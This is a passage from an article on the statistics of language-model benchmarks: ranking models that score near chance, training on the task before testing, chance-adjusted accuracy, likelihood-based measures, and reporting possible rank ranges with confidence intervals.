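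Kendall's tau between the model rankings on two benchmarks averaged 0.52 without this training and 0.76 with it, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the models by how well they predicted recent Wikipedia text. With the training, agreement between that ranking and the one on ANLI rose from 0.40 to 0.73, and for ARC-Challenge it rose from 0.66 to 0.84. ANLI's low figure before training would be expected if many of the models scored near chance, as they often do when the prompt contains no worked examples, but unequal practice could also produce it.

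The method measures how well a model can do after training on the task, not its present performance. It also requires training data, which many newer tests lack, and some commercial providers do not let testers train their models.

Agreement between tests is weaker evidence than it seems. Ranking models by number of parameters would give perfect agreement across all 24 benchmarks but no information about any one task. A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before training and 86% after, and this factor rose with the amount of computation used to train the model originally. The method may therefore rank models mainly by general strength. Zhang and colleagues had also excluded six benchmarks for problems such as training failing to help more than a fifth of the models, so the averages describe tests on which training works.

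Models trained on ANLI also learn cues in the wording of the statements. Equal training gives every model the same chance to learn those cues, but the models that learn them best may not be the best at inference. A tester who uses this method on ANLI should also train a version of each model on the statements alone, and compare how much each model's score improves when the texts are included.

### Using a model's judgement of other solutions

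A model that cannot solve a problem may still recognise which of two solutions is better. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, use such judgements to estimate accuracy more precisely from few questions. For each question, the tested model gives its own answer and also compares two solutions written by other models. The estimate of its accuracy is the average over all questions of

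*y* − *τ* + *m*.

Here *y* is 1 if the model's own answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A separate predictor estimates *τ*, the probability of a right answer given the question, the two solutions and the model's judgement of them. The average of *τ* over many pairs of solutions to the same question is *m*. If the model answers correctly when *τ* is 0.6 and *m* is 0.5, the question counts as 0.9 instead of 1, because the estimated chance of success was 0.1 above the average for that question. Over many questions these corrections average zero, so they reduce the effect of luck on the score without adding bias.

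Dong and colleagues used 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA, to estimate ten models' scores on all 198. Correcting the scores reduced the average error from 5.2 points to between 2.2 and 2.3, depending on which models wrote the solutions. Of the 45 pairs of models, the plain scores put five in the wrong order and tied one, while the corrected scores put three in the wrong order. All ten models answered the same 50 questions, so their results are not independent.

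None of the ten models was near chance, since the lowest scored 43%. One model was near the floor on AIME, solving about 7% of the problems. The correction made its estimate slightly worse, but it could not have improved the estimate because the plain score from half the problems already matched the full score exactly.

The method should not help with models that guess, despite the paper's title. It reduces error only if a model's judgement of two other solutions helps predict whether its own answer is right. When the model picks an option at random, the judgement cannot predict this, so *τ* equals *m* and the estimate is the ordinary accuracy. The estimate is also the ordinary accuracy for a model that always gives the same answer to a question, because its repeated attempts have no random variation to remove.

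A tester could instead count how often the model prefers a correct solution to an incorrect one. Models that tie on the original test might differ clearly on this measure. However, it would have a chance level of 50%, and it would test the ability to check solutions, not to find them.

### A clear ranking of the wrong thing

A measure can separate models and still rank them by something irrelevant. Suppose that on a four-option test, one model gives the letter A an average probability of 28% and another gives it 35%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points across questions. On 1,200 questions, that gap is more than 30 times its standard error. The measure would have an excellent signal-to-noise ratio, but it would rank the models by their bias toward the letter A.

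Likelihood can mislead because a model may find an answer probable just from having read many similar texts. In the *DataDecide* experiments, Magnusson and colleagues also added up the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong. For most small models, this total predicted which text collection was best about as well as the probability of the right answer did. The total counts wrong answers as much as right ones, so it can hardly measure knowledge of the answers. The researchers suggest that it reflects how much a model has read about the subject. A high total is therefore a good reason to expect a larger model trained on the same texts to do well, but it does not show that the small model knows more.

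Bits per byte can improve without a consistent gain in accuracy. *The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026) describes an addition to language models that supplies stored counts of which words usually follow each short sequence. In a later experiment, part of the general counts was replaced with counts from mathematical, medical or legal texts, without further training. Bits per byte improved in all three fields. Average accuracy rose in mathematics and law but not in medicine, and accuracy on individual tests rose in some cases and fell in others. Accuracy was also noisier, so the mixed results don't rule out a small real gain. But counts from legal texts would make both right and wrong legal answers more probable, so accuracy would hardly change.

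The strongest evidence against likelihood comes from comparing models of different origins. Van Adrichem and colleagues also ranked their seven near-tied models by the probability each model gave to the worked solutions. Kendall's tau with the true order was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on HLE, no better than a random ranking. These models came from several companies, which had trained them further to follow instructions. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that ranking models by how well they predicted ordinary text before any practice agreed with their later benchmark rankings at 0.78 for base models, but only 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones.

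Developers can therefore reasonably use likelihood to compare versions of one base model, but it is a poor way to rank finished products on a public leaderboard. In either case, testers can check whether the measure reflects familiarity with the wording by calculating it for a wrong option, or for the right option without its question. If the models stay in the same order, it probably does. Testers can also try the measure on models of the same kind that score well above chance, to see whether it ranks them in the same order as accuracy does.

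Sometimes models have no single correct order. A common alternative to average accuracy is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. On AIME, this measure ranked the seven models in the same order as average accuracy for up to 50 attempts. On HLE, agreement between the two rankings fell from 0.62 with five attempts to 0.05 with 50. A model that occasionally solves many different problems can score higher on this measure than one that reliably solves a few, yet have lower average accuracy. Testers have to decide which kind of performance matters before they can judge whether a substitute for accuracy ranks models correctly.

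### Subtracting the chance level

A simpler idea is to remove the points that come from guessing. With *c* for the chance level, the adjusted score is

(accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. Under the guessing formula, it estimates the share of questions a model knows.

Correcting accuracy for chance cannot change the ranking of models on a single test, because it subtracts the chance score *c* from every score and divides the result by 1 − *c*. The gaps between scores grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *c*), but so do their standard errors. On a three-option test, scores of 35% and 37% become 2.5% and 5.5%, so the second looks more than twice as good as the first although the evidence is the same.

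Van Adrichem and colleagues prove a general version of this point for forecasting. If each model's score on an easier test depends only on its score on the original test, no forecast based on the easier scores can beat the best forecast based on the original ones. Their example is a test that gives the model the right answer with probability *H*. The expected score is then *H* + (1 − *H*) × accuracy, which is the guessing formula with *H* as the chance level.

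The adjustment can change how models rank by average score when the tests have different chance levels. Here are the results of two invented models on a yes/no test and a ten-option test.

| | Yes/no test | Ten-option test | Average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 70% | 40% | 55.0% | 36.7% |
| Model J | 62% | 50% | 56.0% | 34.2% |

Model J leads on plain accuracy, but Model H leads after the adjustment, which doubles the gap between them on the yes/no test and widens the gap on the other test by only a ninth. The adjusted figure is better for averaging the share of questions each model can answer without guessing. However, the adjustment also doubles the random error from the yes/no test, so a near-chance result there can dominate the average.

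Models that score below chance get a negative adjusted score. Setting negative scores to zero would hide the difference between a model that guesses and one that makes systematic errors, and would raise the average of any model that fell below chance only through bad luck.

### What to report when models cannot be separated

Testers often have no access to probabilities, no worked solutions and no way to train the models. Their remaining option is to report near-chance scores in a form that readers won't mistake for a ranking. The table does this for the five models from the first section and an invented stronger model, K, on a 1,000-item test with three evenly balanced labels.

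| Model | Accuracy (95% interval) | Answers: entailment / neutral / contradiction | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 61.0% (58.0–64.0) | 330 / 341 / 329 | 1 |
| A | 35.0% (32.0–38.0) | 338 / 329 / 333 | 2–6 |
| B | 34.2% (31.3–37.1) | 12 / 961 / 27 | 2–6 |
| C | 33.5% (30.6–36.4) | 301 / 402 / 297 | 2–6 |
| *Chance level* | *33.3%* | | |
| D | 32.9% (30.0–35.8) | 345 / 310 / 345 | 2–6 |
| E | 32.1% (29.2–35.0) | 620 / 190 / 190 | 2–6 |

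The chance line shows that five of the six intervals include the accuracy expected from guessing. The label counts show that B nearly always answered "neutral" and that E favoured "entailment", patterns that accuracy alone would not show. If the labels were unbalanced, the table would also need a line for the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

The last column gives each model a range of possible ranks instead of a single rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The significance tests should compare each pair of models directly, because two models' confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between them is significant. The tests should also correct for the number of pairs. A range works better than sorting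 models into tied groups, because one model may tie with two others that differ significantly from each other.

Zhang and colleagues apply a similar rule in a chart comparing how two benchmarks rank their 61 models. They reorder the models to make the two rankings as similar as the confidence intervals allow, so the chart shows only statistically significant changes in rank.

Confidence intervals do not account for differences in method, so the report also has to state the prompt, the answer format, how many attempts or prompts the tester tried, and how the score was calculated from the model's output. Dong and colleagues list four published or measured scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on GPQA Diamond: 40.2%, 55.7%, 59.1% and 65.2%. With 198 questions, sampling error gives each score a margin of about 7 points, which is too small to explain the 25-point range. Publishing every model's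 answer to every question would let others recalculate the scores and make paired comparisons.
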